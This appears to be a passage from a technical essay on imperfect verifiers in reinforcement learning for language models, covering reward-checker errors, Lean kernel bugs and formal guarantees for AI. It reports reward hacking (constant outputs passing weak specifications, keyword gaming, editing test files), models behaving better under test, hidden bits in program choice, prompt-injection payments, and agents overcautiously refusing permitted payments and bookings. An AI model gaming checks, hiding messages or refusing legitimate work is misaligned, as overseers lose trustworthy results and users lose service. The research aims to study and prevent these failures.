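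The same error rates slow learning more on harder tasks. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a model that succeeds half the time learns at about 70% of the speed it would have with a perfect checker. A model that succeeds 2% of the time learns at about 31% of that speed. At the 2% success rate, 86% of rewarded attempts are wrong, because the model makes far more wrong attempts than correct ones.

Experiments support part of this theory. *Rate or Fate?* trained models to write Python with artificial errors in the reward, and performance improved when a + b was below 1 and declined when it was above 1. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 76% after training without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict.

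More computation may not make up for the errors either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics and found that the loss in accuracy persisted with many more attempts per problem. In Rad's experiments, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. At the same value of a + b, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

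### How training finds the errors

The formula assumes that every wrong attempt has the same chance of acceptance, which is a poor description of a formal checker with a weak specification. For Cowbell Packing, Dafny can accept the answer 0 every time and should never accept −1. The rate a is then an average over the wrong answers the model gives, and training changes which ones it gives.

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, 2% return a constant that the weak specification allows, and 78% contain errors that the checker catches. The checker accepts 2 of every 80 wrong attempts, so a is 2.5%. It also rejects a tenth of the correct attempts because they time out, so b is 10%. That makes 1 − a − b a reassuring 0.875.

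The simplest way to train the model is to have it imitate its accepted attempts in proportion to how often they occur. These include 18 correct attempts for every 2 constants, so after one round 90% of the model's attempts are correct and 10% are constants. The only wrong attempts left are now constants, which the checker always accepts, so a has risen from 2.5% to 100% and 1 − a − b is now −0.1. In each later round, the checker accepts all the constants but rejects a tenth of the correct attempts. After 22 rounds, most of the model's attempts are constants.

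Without the timeouts, constants would have stayed at about 9%. The false rejections gave them the advantage, and real program verifiers are likely to favor constants in the same way. A correct solution may need a loop invariant that the model can't find or the verifier can't prove, while "result := 0" needs no invariant.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* reports a similar jump in experiments on adding long decimal numbers. Under the rule from the opening section, which accepted any answer within an interval around the true value, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, and the model stopped improving.

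Another faulty checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared to 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and invented the output instead of doing the sum, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the accepted pattern, and on whether responses with that pattern tended to be right. A rare pattern that usually came with wrong answers tended to disappear.

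In most training runs, nobody knows the true score of each attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can compute it. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The rules depend on ten features, such as the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can determine exactly which ones mattered to each decision.

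A lenient checker scored each explanation on how far its cited features were enough to determine the decision. The score did not penalise unnecessary features, so the model learned to add them. In one explanation late in training, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact checker raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The Cowbell specification had a similar gap, because it did not require the model to solve the problem.

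Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each checker before training, on pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew. The lenient checker preferred the worse explanation in about 21% of pairs. Together with a short trial run, this kind of test predicted the type of failure that would follow, but not its severity. The test also requires true scores, which most tasks lack.

A model doesn't exploit every consistent error in the check. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied false acceptances caused by incomplete test suites. These errors raised the training reward by about 8 points but didn't reduce accuracy on new tasks, and they didn't become more common over 800 training steps. Training can reinforce an accepted mistake only if the model makes it often enough.

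### Correcting for known error rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checker's errors as random and adjusts training to compensate.

Their "backward" correction reverses the formula for the expected reward. If a and b are known, it replaces each reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

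With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted attempt receives a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. The checker accepts correct attempts 80% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, so a correct attempt averages 1 and a wrong one averages 0. A perfect checker would give the same averages, but individual rewards vary more with this one, and the variation grows rapidly as a + b approaches 1. The developer must apply the correction after GRPO has standardised the rewards, because standardising would cancel it.

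The "forward" correction instead changes the weight of each update and needs only the false rejection rate b. Cai and colleagues estimate b during training by having a small language model recheck some rejected answers, and they find this version more stable when errors are frequent. *Checking the Checkers* reports that their corrections improved on an uncorrected rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

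These methods can reduce some of the harm from random errors, but they don't help with a weak specification. The backward correction gives every accepted attempt a reward of 1.29, so "result := 0" still gets the same reward as a correct program. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) makes a similar assumption, using one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, and leaves rates that vary between tasks to future work. In another experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, and the forward correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

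*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested a different remedy, replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep the model improving where it would otherwise have levelled off. Preventing the collapse caused by the word "python" required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker accepted, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

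## What a passed check certifies

When a checker accepts an output, it establishes only that a particular formal object satisfies a given specification under given assumptions, provided the trusted base is correct. The *trusted base* is everything that must work properly for the verdict to be reliable, including the checker's own code.

For the left-to-right array search, the object is the text of the Dafny function, and the specification is the three conditions on the position it returns. The trusted base includes Dafny, its solver and the compiler that turns the function into a running program. The assumptions include several about the computer that are easy to forget, such as that it has enough memory and that nothing else changes the program's data while it runs (Computer Things, *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, 2025).

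A specification can be too weak, as it was for Cowbell Packing, even when nobody is trying to cheat. The newsletter's example is leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Several programmers have proved versions of it correct, but only for length as the programming language counts characters. A Hebrew letter with several marks counts as several characters but takes up one space on the screen, so the function adds too little padding.

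In October 2025, the newsletter rated bugs in the checker itself as much rarer than any other cause of trouble. In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean keeps its trusted base small by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it. A person, a tactic or an AI can produce the Lean proof, and only the kernel that checks it has to be correct. Dafny's trusted base is larger, because an error in either its translation into proof obligations or the solver could let a faulty program pass.

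The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a second kernel that another developer had written independently in Rust.

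In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions. Nanoda made that check but had a bug elsewhere, and the false proof got past both. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, but the week-old copy that accepted the proof still had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

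Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, so a model that learned to use this bug could have earned full reward on every statement in its training set, including those with no valid proof. The Lean team posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blamed Lean's design. Isabelle, which Paulson created, derives complicated kinds of definition from a few basic axioms outside its kernel, so a mistake in a derivation can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean builds more of these definitions into its kernel, where a mistake could let a false theorem through. Paulson acknowledged that Isabelle had had soundness bugs too. He also doubted the value of second checkers, since he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that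 got past a proof assistant's own kernel.

Within days, a researcher at OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second kernel can reject what the first would accept, but it doesn't answer Paulson's point about false proofs found in practice, because these errors came from a deliberate search. The Collatz disproof needed two different bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda to get past both kernels.

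A false proof can also look checked without getting past the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a few lines of nonsense with the blue ticks that Lean's editor puts beside an accepted theorem. The ticks appeared because of a bug in how Lean handled text. A training program that relied on the same signal could reward a proof that the kernel never accepted.

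### Verified kernels

Since October 2026, Lean has come with formally verified kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the first, con-leche. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, a structure in which all the accepted statements are true. "False" isn't true in any structure, so con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of it.

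This result assumes that set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel also checked the proof. A bug in that kernel would matter only if Claude's proof happened to depend on the bug, so this check is less circular than it may look.

Con-leche could still give a wrong answer because of a bug in Lean's compiler or in its runtime, the code that manages memory and other basic operations while a program runs. The experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime in April 2026. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to exploit bugs in both Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's.

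Con-leche checks all of Lean's mathematics library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. That speed would make a second check practical for a developer who trains a model on Lean's results, especially since only accepted proofs need one.

There is little sign so far that models look for these bugs unprompted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to, and he regards the reported cases as publicity stunts. He is well placed to hear of such attempts, but his remark concerns agents in use, and training could reinforce an exploit that a model first found by accident. Models already use easier ways to avoid proving a statement, such as the forbidden commands that Ma's audit caught.

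The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends checking them with Comparator, which compares a finished proof with a trusted statement of the theorem, together with several kernels. Even after this check, the user has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox is secure, that no single bug affects every kernel, and that the trusted statement contains no human error.

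### Four questions about the Riemann hypothesis

The Xena Project asks four questions about a Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid. In November 2026, volunteers worked through all four for Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

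Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A successful build can also be misleading. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises users to confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem, because otherwise Lean never checks that proof.

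The next step is to list the axioms a theorem depends on. Lean's editor can show blue ticks beside a theorem that relies on an unfinished proof elsewhere, because the ticks cover only the theorem's own proof. Lean records each unfinished proof as an axiom, so the list shows when a theorem relies on one. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's code compiled and that its main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

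Separate kernels then checked the proof. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche and several others also accepted it. They read an export, a file that contains the finished proof and no code that could interfere with the check. Two programs confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Lean's mathematics library. The day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The separate checks mattered because Alpöge's code used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug behind Ilunga's false proof.

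### The program verified and the program used

Even a flawless kernel checks only the object it receives, which may differ from the one people use. Ma and colleagues evaluated both objects in one experiment on SWE-Proof. The model had to submit a Nagini program with its proof, along with a patch for the real project, which their other SWE-Proof tests did not require.

Nagini checked only the first of these. The team graded the patch with the project's own tests, which the model never saw. The reward rose with the share of failing tests that the patch fixed, fell with the share of passing tests that it broke, and included a bonus for a complete repair. The team ran the experiment with and without the specialist model that fills in proof annotations. Both runs started from models already trained to write verified programs.

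| Test issues | At the start | Best result in training |
|---|---|---|
| Proof verified, without the specialist | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Issue resolved, without the specialist | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Proof verified, with the specialist | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| Issue resolved, with the specialist | 59.6% | 72.5% |

At the start of the run without the specialist, the model verified its program for 84.4% of the issues and resolved 62.4%. So for at least 22% of the issues, it had a complete proof but its patch failed.

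Training without the specialist brought more verified proofs, but resolved issues showed no significant trend (p = 0.67). If training had no effect on the patches, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about two thirds of the time. The 6.4-point rise in resolved issues is the difference between the first result and the best of many, and some later result will usually beat the first by chance.

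With the specialist, resolved issues and verified proofs both rose by about 0.3 points per training step, and both trends were significant. Ma's team concludes that the two skills improved together. The joint rise doesn't show that writing proofs made the patches better, because training also rewarded the patches directly. A comparison with a run rewarded for patches alone could separate the two effects.

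A smaller gap remains even when the verified code is the code that runs. The April experiment tested lean-zip, a file compression program written by AI agents. The agents had also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another agent ran the program 105 million times on inputs designed to break it and found no memory errors in the verified code. Besides the error in Lean's runtime, the agent found that a malformed file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified.

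A proof can also apply to an idealised version of a program. According to Computer Things, published proofs of binary search, a fast way to search a sorted list, assumed that whole numbers have no upper limit. Binary search finds the middle of a range by adding two positions and halving the sum. In many languages a standard whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so adding two positions near 1.5 billion gives a wrong result. Programs based on the algorithm failed for this reason, even though the proofs were right about the algorithm itself.

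### Assumptions about roads and people

A proof about the physical world relies on a description of that world, and its conclusion can be false if the description is wrong. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) and brakes the moment a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. If braking reduces its speed by a metres per second every second, the car stops after v²/2a metres, where v is its starting speed. Under the assumption that a is at least 7, a checker can prove that the car stops within 14 metres and never hits the pedestrian. On a wet road where a is 4, the car needs 24.5 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian even though the proof is valid.

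People are harder to model than brakes, partly because they respond to the system itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that a million safe test miles may not predict the next million because, for example, drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. That change would also undermine a proof that assumed drivers' behavior would stay the same.

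A language model can write the description of the world, but this adds another possible source of error. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unclear whether their meaning was also correct.

### The dispute over guarantees for AI in the world

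Dalrymple's team wants developers of powerful AI to provide formal guarantees about its effects. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Without a world model, a verifier can establish only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a robot never commands its arm to exceed a certain speed. To prove that the arm never injures anyone, the verifier also needs a model of where people are and how they move.

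They mainly argue that tests can miss rare or deliberately hidden failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. It ruled out certain failures caused by bugs in the code but guaranteed nothing about the landing. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Despite enormous investment, no self-driving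 car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require a simulation of the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. According to a reply posted with the essay, the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This specification is much more realistic because a program can compare sequences with a list, but the machine could still produce a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

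Martinez Suñe also disputes Dickson's claim that advocates mostly expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple's team does allow a guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of harm. This goal is more modest, but the probability still comes from the world model. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the approach therefore only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort studying possible threats directly.

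*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that no model is perfect but argues that a model can be cautious enough to be useful. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that might. In the braking example, the modeller could assume only that a is at least 3. The car would then have to slow to about 11 metres per second to be sure of stopping within 20 metres, and the proof would cover both the wet road and the dry one. Allowing for more conditions restricts the system further. Covering ice, with a as low as 1, would lower the limit to about 6 metres per second.

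Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer backup when they differ. The proof establishes safety if the model holds, and the monitor checks for signs that it doesn't. A critic who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper therefore goes too far in commenting on the essay that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Timing is the more practical difficulty, because a car that detects ice only when it brakes has no time to switch to a backup.

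Another commenter asks how anyone could build such a cautious model of human psychology. Ammann replies to critics that a specification can be written for one setting and that the approach doesn't have to solve every AI risk. That is reasonable for a robot in a fenced-off workspace, but it doesn't help with a chatbot that might manipulate its users, because no one has a model of all the ways a person might react.

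Learned models could extend what developers can verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that improve a model of their surroundings as they act and track the model's error. If a model predicts positions to within two metres, a proof can add a two-metre safety margin. But a measured error is reliable only in conditions like those where it was measured.

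There is more agreement about software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for limits on which systems an AI agent can enter and which files it can read or change, but notes that verification can't remove every risk. *When the World Is the Test Suite* finds that requirements in the physical world are easier to specify when they are small and stable, such as speed limits and boundaries that a robot must not cross. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists broader world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but describes them as still challenging to construct. A developer can already use a checker to reward plans that stay within a speed limit, but rewarding plans that provably harm no one would require a world model that nobody has built yet.

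### From one verified output to the next

A passed check shows that an output meets its specification, regardless of what produced it. A developer who checks every output therefore doesn't have to trust the model about the properties in the specification. For the same reason, a passed check is poor evidence that the model is reliable. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of producing at least one accepted proof in 100 independent attempts.

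Repeated checks do give information about the next output. If n independent outputs all pass, the 95% upper limit on the model's failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With one output the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing, and with 100 it is about 3%. This calculation applies only to tasks drawn from the same source as the ones tested. Ma's trained model did far worse in Rust than in Dafny, so its results in one language poorly predicted its results in the other.

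Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a model could also recognise features found only in the test environment and behave better there than elsewhere. They add that a system can fail to adopt the intended goal even when its developers have specified it correctly. A model rewarded for verified code may learn to write correct programs in general, or only to satisfy the verifier when one is present. Its accepted programs could look the same in both cases.

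Proving something about the model itself would avoid this uncertainty, but current tools are far from being able to do this. Hatfield-Dodds notes that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than formal verification can usefully handle. The model's arithmetic also involves rounding, so a proof that treats the parameters as exact real numbers may not apply to the program that runs.

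An untrusted model can also choose among the programs that meet the specification. If 1,024 programs would pass the check, its choice can carry 10 bits of hidden information, for instance to another AI system that reads the code. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the accepted solution is the only one. The model could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few ordinary programming tasks have a single correct solution, so Ammann also proposes a weaker version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

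## Combining formal checks with human judgement

Even a flawless checker covers only the requirements that someone has written formally. Many everyday requests also depend on qualities such as tact, so developers have to decide which judgements people still need to make and how to combine those judgements with the checks.

### Sorting the requirements of one request

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic's chatbot about a headache that has lasted all day. Paracetamol hasn't helped, and the patient is frightened and wants to take more. The clinic might set these requirements for the reply.

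| Requirement | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | The word count | Nothing |
| Gives the clinic's phone number | Whether the number appears | Nothing |
| Keeps within the daily dose limit | The total dose against the limit | How much the patient has already taken, if the message is vague |
| Sends patients with warning signs to urgent care | Whether the reply does so when a sign is on record | Whether the patient's words describe such a sign |
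| Answers the patient's real worry | Nothing reliable | All of it |
| Is calm without being dismissive | Nothing reliable | All of it |

A change to the task can make a requirement checkable. If a drug's limit is 4,000 mg in 24 hours and the patient has taken 3,000 mg, a program can reject a reply that suggests another 2,000 mg. But if the patient writes only "a few tablets since breakfast", the program can't calculate how much they have taken. The clinic could solve this with a form where patients enter the number of tablets.

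Some requirements are hard to formalise because they are vague. *interwhen* (2026), a system that checks a model's reasoning as it works, gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example. A clinic could replace this with "within ten minutes", but someone has to choose the number. Other requirements are hard to formalise because people disagree about them, as the three psychiatrists in the opening section did about suicide, and whoever writes the formal rule would have to choose between their views.

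*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well generated code and a reasoning model could pick which of two responses better followed an instruction. When the worse response broke only a rule about length, format or keywords, the code chose correctly 60.6% of the time and the model 31.5%. When it broke only a requirement about style or content, the code chose correctly 13.2% of the time and the model 48.1%. Scores so far below 50% probably mean that ties counted as errors, but the model was still an unreliable substitute for a person on style and content.

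### Checking instructions by program

Checks on length, format and keywords are easy to reuse. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 29 kinds of constraint, each with a short Python function to check it, and added 25 from an existing benchmark. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 training prompts, made by attaching these constraints to ordinary requests.

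Training with GRPO on these checks made an 8-billion-parameter model much better at following constraints, including kinds it had not trained on. It also taught the model to neglect the request itself. In one example, the model had to say how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, in an answer of at least 972 words with certain required words and at least six highlighted passages. The published answer consists of the required words, highlighted and repeated, and never mentions the shop's profit.

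Pyatkin and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a score from a reward model trained on preferences. If a response earns any reward V from the checks, its final reward is V + 1 when the preference score is above a threshold and V − 0.5 otherwise. A response that earns nothing from the checks gets no bonus.

| Training | Constraints of kinds seen in training | New kinds of constraint | General answer quality |
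|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference score restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the gain on new constraints. A language model judged the general quality, so these figures don't directly measure what people would prefer.

The team also used the checks to make preference pairs, in which the preferred response met every constraint and the other broke at least one. On the same prompts, DPO scored 79.7 and GRPO 89.7 on the familiar constraints. The gap was much smaller on new constraints, where DPO scored 29.3 and GRPO 30.6. Pairs were hard to collect because the models that wrote the responses tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones.

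### Gated and summed rewards

Let c be the share of checks that a response passes and s a score from 0 to 1 for the qualities that need judgement, usually from a reward model trained on human preferences. A *summed reward* adds the two with a weight w:

R = w × c + (1 − w) × s.

A *gated reward* counts quality only if the response passes every check:

R = s if c = 1, and R = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the clinic has five checks and sets w to 0.5. One reply passes all five but is curt, while the other is warm and reassuring but gives a dose above the limit.

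| Reply | Checks passed | Quality | Summed reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but curt | 5 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Warm but exceeds the dose limit | 4 of 5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |

The dangerous reply has the higher sum because it loses only 0.1 for the failed check and gains 0.25 for better style. For one failed check to outweigh any difference in style, w/5 would have to exceed 1 − w, so w would have to exceed 5/6. With 20 checks, w would have to exceed 20/21, which leaves almost no reward for tact.

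Pyatkin and colleagues' formula only partly gates the bonus on the checks, because a response can qualify without passing all of them. If a prompt has three constraints worth 1 point each, a response that meets two and gets a high score from the reward model earns 3, while one that meets all three but gets a low score earns 2.5.

Peng and colleagues averaged two scores for each response. Code gave a 1 if the response met all the constraints on length, format and keywords, and a 0 otherwise. A language model scored the remaining constraints the same way. A response that fails only one check therefore earns 0.5, whichever check it fails. Training with this average still raised one model's score on a standard instruction-following test from 68.4% to 84.5%, and using either score alone worked noticeably worse. An average can be good enough when all the constraints matter about equally, but it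 is less suitable when some matter far more than others, as a dose limit does compared with a word limit.

Gates also have drawbacks. Like any pass-or-fail reward, a gate provides no training signal when every reply in a GRPO group fails. It can also give a passing response no more reward than a failing one. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), a correct answer earns full reward up to 8,000 tokens, half at 10,000 and nothing at 12,000, the same as a wrong answer.

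*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a compromise in which the reward model ranks responses only against others that got the same pass or fail result from the checker. For example, failing responses might score between 0 and 0.2 and passing ones between 0.8 and 1. The model being trained could then learn from differences among responses that all failed, but a failing response could not score above a passing one, however highly the reward model rated it.

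*Norms at a Price* (2026) raises the deeper objection that a single trained function records how strongly each consideration counts, but not which one overrides another or why. A gate puts the dose limit above tact when it calculates the reward, but the model learns only from the resulting numbers. The model may therefore keep to the limit only where doing so earned more reward in training.

### Learning style from human demonstrations

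Developers can also learn what people value from work that people have already done. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish human outputs from the model's. The model's reward is gated:

R = c × D,

where c is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced it. The discriminator keeps training alongside the model, so a habit that gives the model away soon stops paying.

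In the story-writing experiment, for example, about 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than 50% of those from a model trained without the discriminator. If tone were the only clue and the discriminator saw equal numbers of each, its best estimate of the probability that a human wrote an ominous story would be 10/(10 + 50), or 0.17. For any other story it would be 90/(90 + 50), or 0.64. The model would get a higher reward for stories that aren't ominous until its share of ominous stories matched the human share, when both estimates would be 0.5.

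The main experiment, on bug fixing, used 22,000 human repairs to competition programs as demonstrations and the programs' tests as the check. After training on the tests alone, the model rewrote whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to. With the discriminator, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and the edits were very close in size to the human ones. Small edits are only one part of good style, and the team didn't ask programmers which repairs they preferred.

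In a third experiment, the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answers. Damani and colleagues compared the product c × D with the sum c + D, and the sum was much worse at preventing this cheating. The table shows why, using made-up values of D for a group of four attempts.

| Attempt | c | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
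| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.14 |

GRPO makes the cheating attempt more likely when the scores are added, because its total is above average, and less likely when they are multiplied, because its product is below average. Without the honest success, the cheating attempt would be above average either way, so multiplying works best if the model can already solve some of the problems, as this one could.

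With the product, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated on about 1% of problems. Another language model wrote the demonstrations in this experiment, and 10% of them contained cheating, so the discriminator still worked with some flawed examples. On bug fixing, the sum and the product gave similar results.

The method needs many demonstrations, and its results depend on what the discriminator is given. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied mostly on their length, and the model's stories kept getting longer and then shorter. Short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better. The "check" for stories was a language model's preference, so only the other two experiments combine demonstrations with a test that a program can run.

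### Filters and separate stages

A developer can also keep the check and the human judgement separate. In the simplest arrangement, a program discards every response that fails the check, and people rank the rest. If the chatbot writes eight replies and three pass, the clinic's staff have three pairs to compare instead of 28. They also don't have to do the dose arithmetic, which they might get wrong. But they would never see a good reply that the program wrongly rejected, so the clinic should also show them a few rejected replies.

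Another option is to train on human examples first and on checks afterwards, but the second stage can undo the first. Damani and colleagues tried this on the task where the model could cheat, using three settings for the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. All three models cheated more than 96% of the time. The penalty compares probabilities token by token, and a cheating answer can share many tokens with an honest one. Pyatkin and colleagues' model had also been trained on preferences before training on checks lowered its general quality. Introducing preference rewards near the end, as DeepSeek did with R1, leaves less subsequent training on checks that could undo their effect.

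### Written policies as training feedback

Companies already have written policies for their staff, and some of these translate into logic. A bank might allow an AI agent to send money only to a recipient whom the customer has named or paid before. A program can check each payment against this rule before it goes through.

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used such verdicts to train the agent as well as to block it. The agent worked on simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which some emails and files contained planted instructions, such as an order to pay an attacker. In the DPO pairs, the preferred responses were runs that completed the task without breaking a rule, and the rejected responses were runs that broke one, cut off just after the forbidden action. Yu also trained models with rejected runs chosen in other ways.

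| Rejected runs in the pairs | Runs that broke a rule after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Failed runs that broke no rule | 31.9% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% |
| Any failed runs | 20.2% |
| Runs that broke a rule | 10.3% |

The comparison is good evidence that the policy verdicts themselves helped, since the models were trained on the same preferred responses with the same method. Successful attacks also fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose slightly.

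However, some of the improvement came from avoiding whole kinds of action, since an agent that never acts breaks few rules. Permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, because the compliant training runs contained no payments for the model to learn from. In travel, task success fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. On a separate airline test, the trained agent made no changes to bookings in 60 simulated conversations. Yu concludes that the training data must show each restricted action in both permitted and forbidden contexts, though this was not always enough.

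The rules used in formal checks can be wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to extract rules from an airline's and a shop's policies, and found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. The instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. A program could find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. To find structurally sound rules that refuse legitimate requests, the team replayed the rules on recorded conversations. One rule from an earlier test had refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in conversations that ended well. Yu recommends the same replay before training, since a bad rule would otherwise teach the agent to refuse legitimate requests.

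*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic to write rules for procedures with several steps. The rule G (search → F cite), for example, requires the agent to cite something after every search. The reward is a sum, with half for the weighted share of rules obeyed, a quarter for the right answer and a quarter for similarity to a reference sequence of actions. An agent that follows the procedure perfectly but gives a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.775. This weighting suits work such as medical triage, where skipping a required check is a serious error even if the advice turns out to be right.

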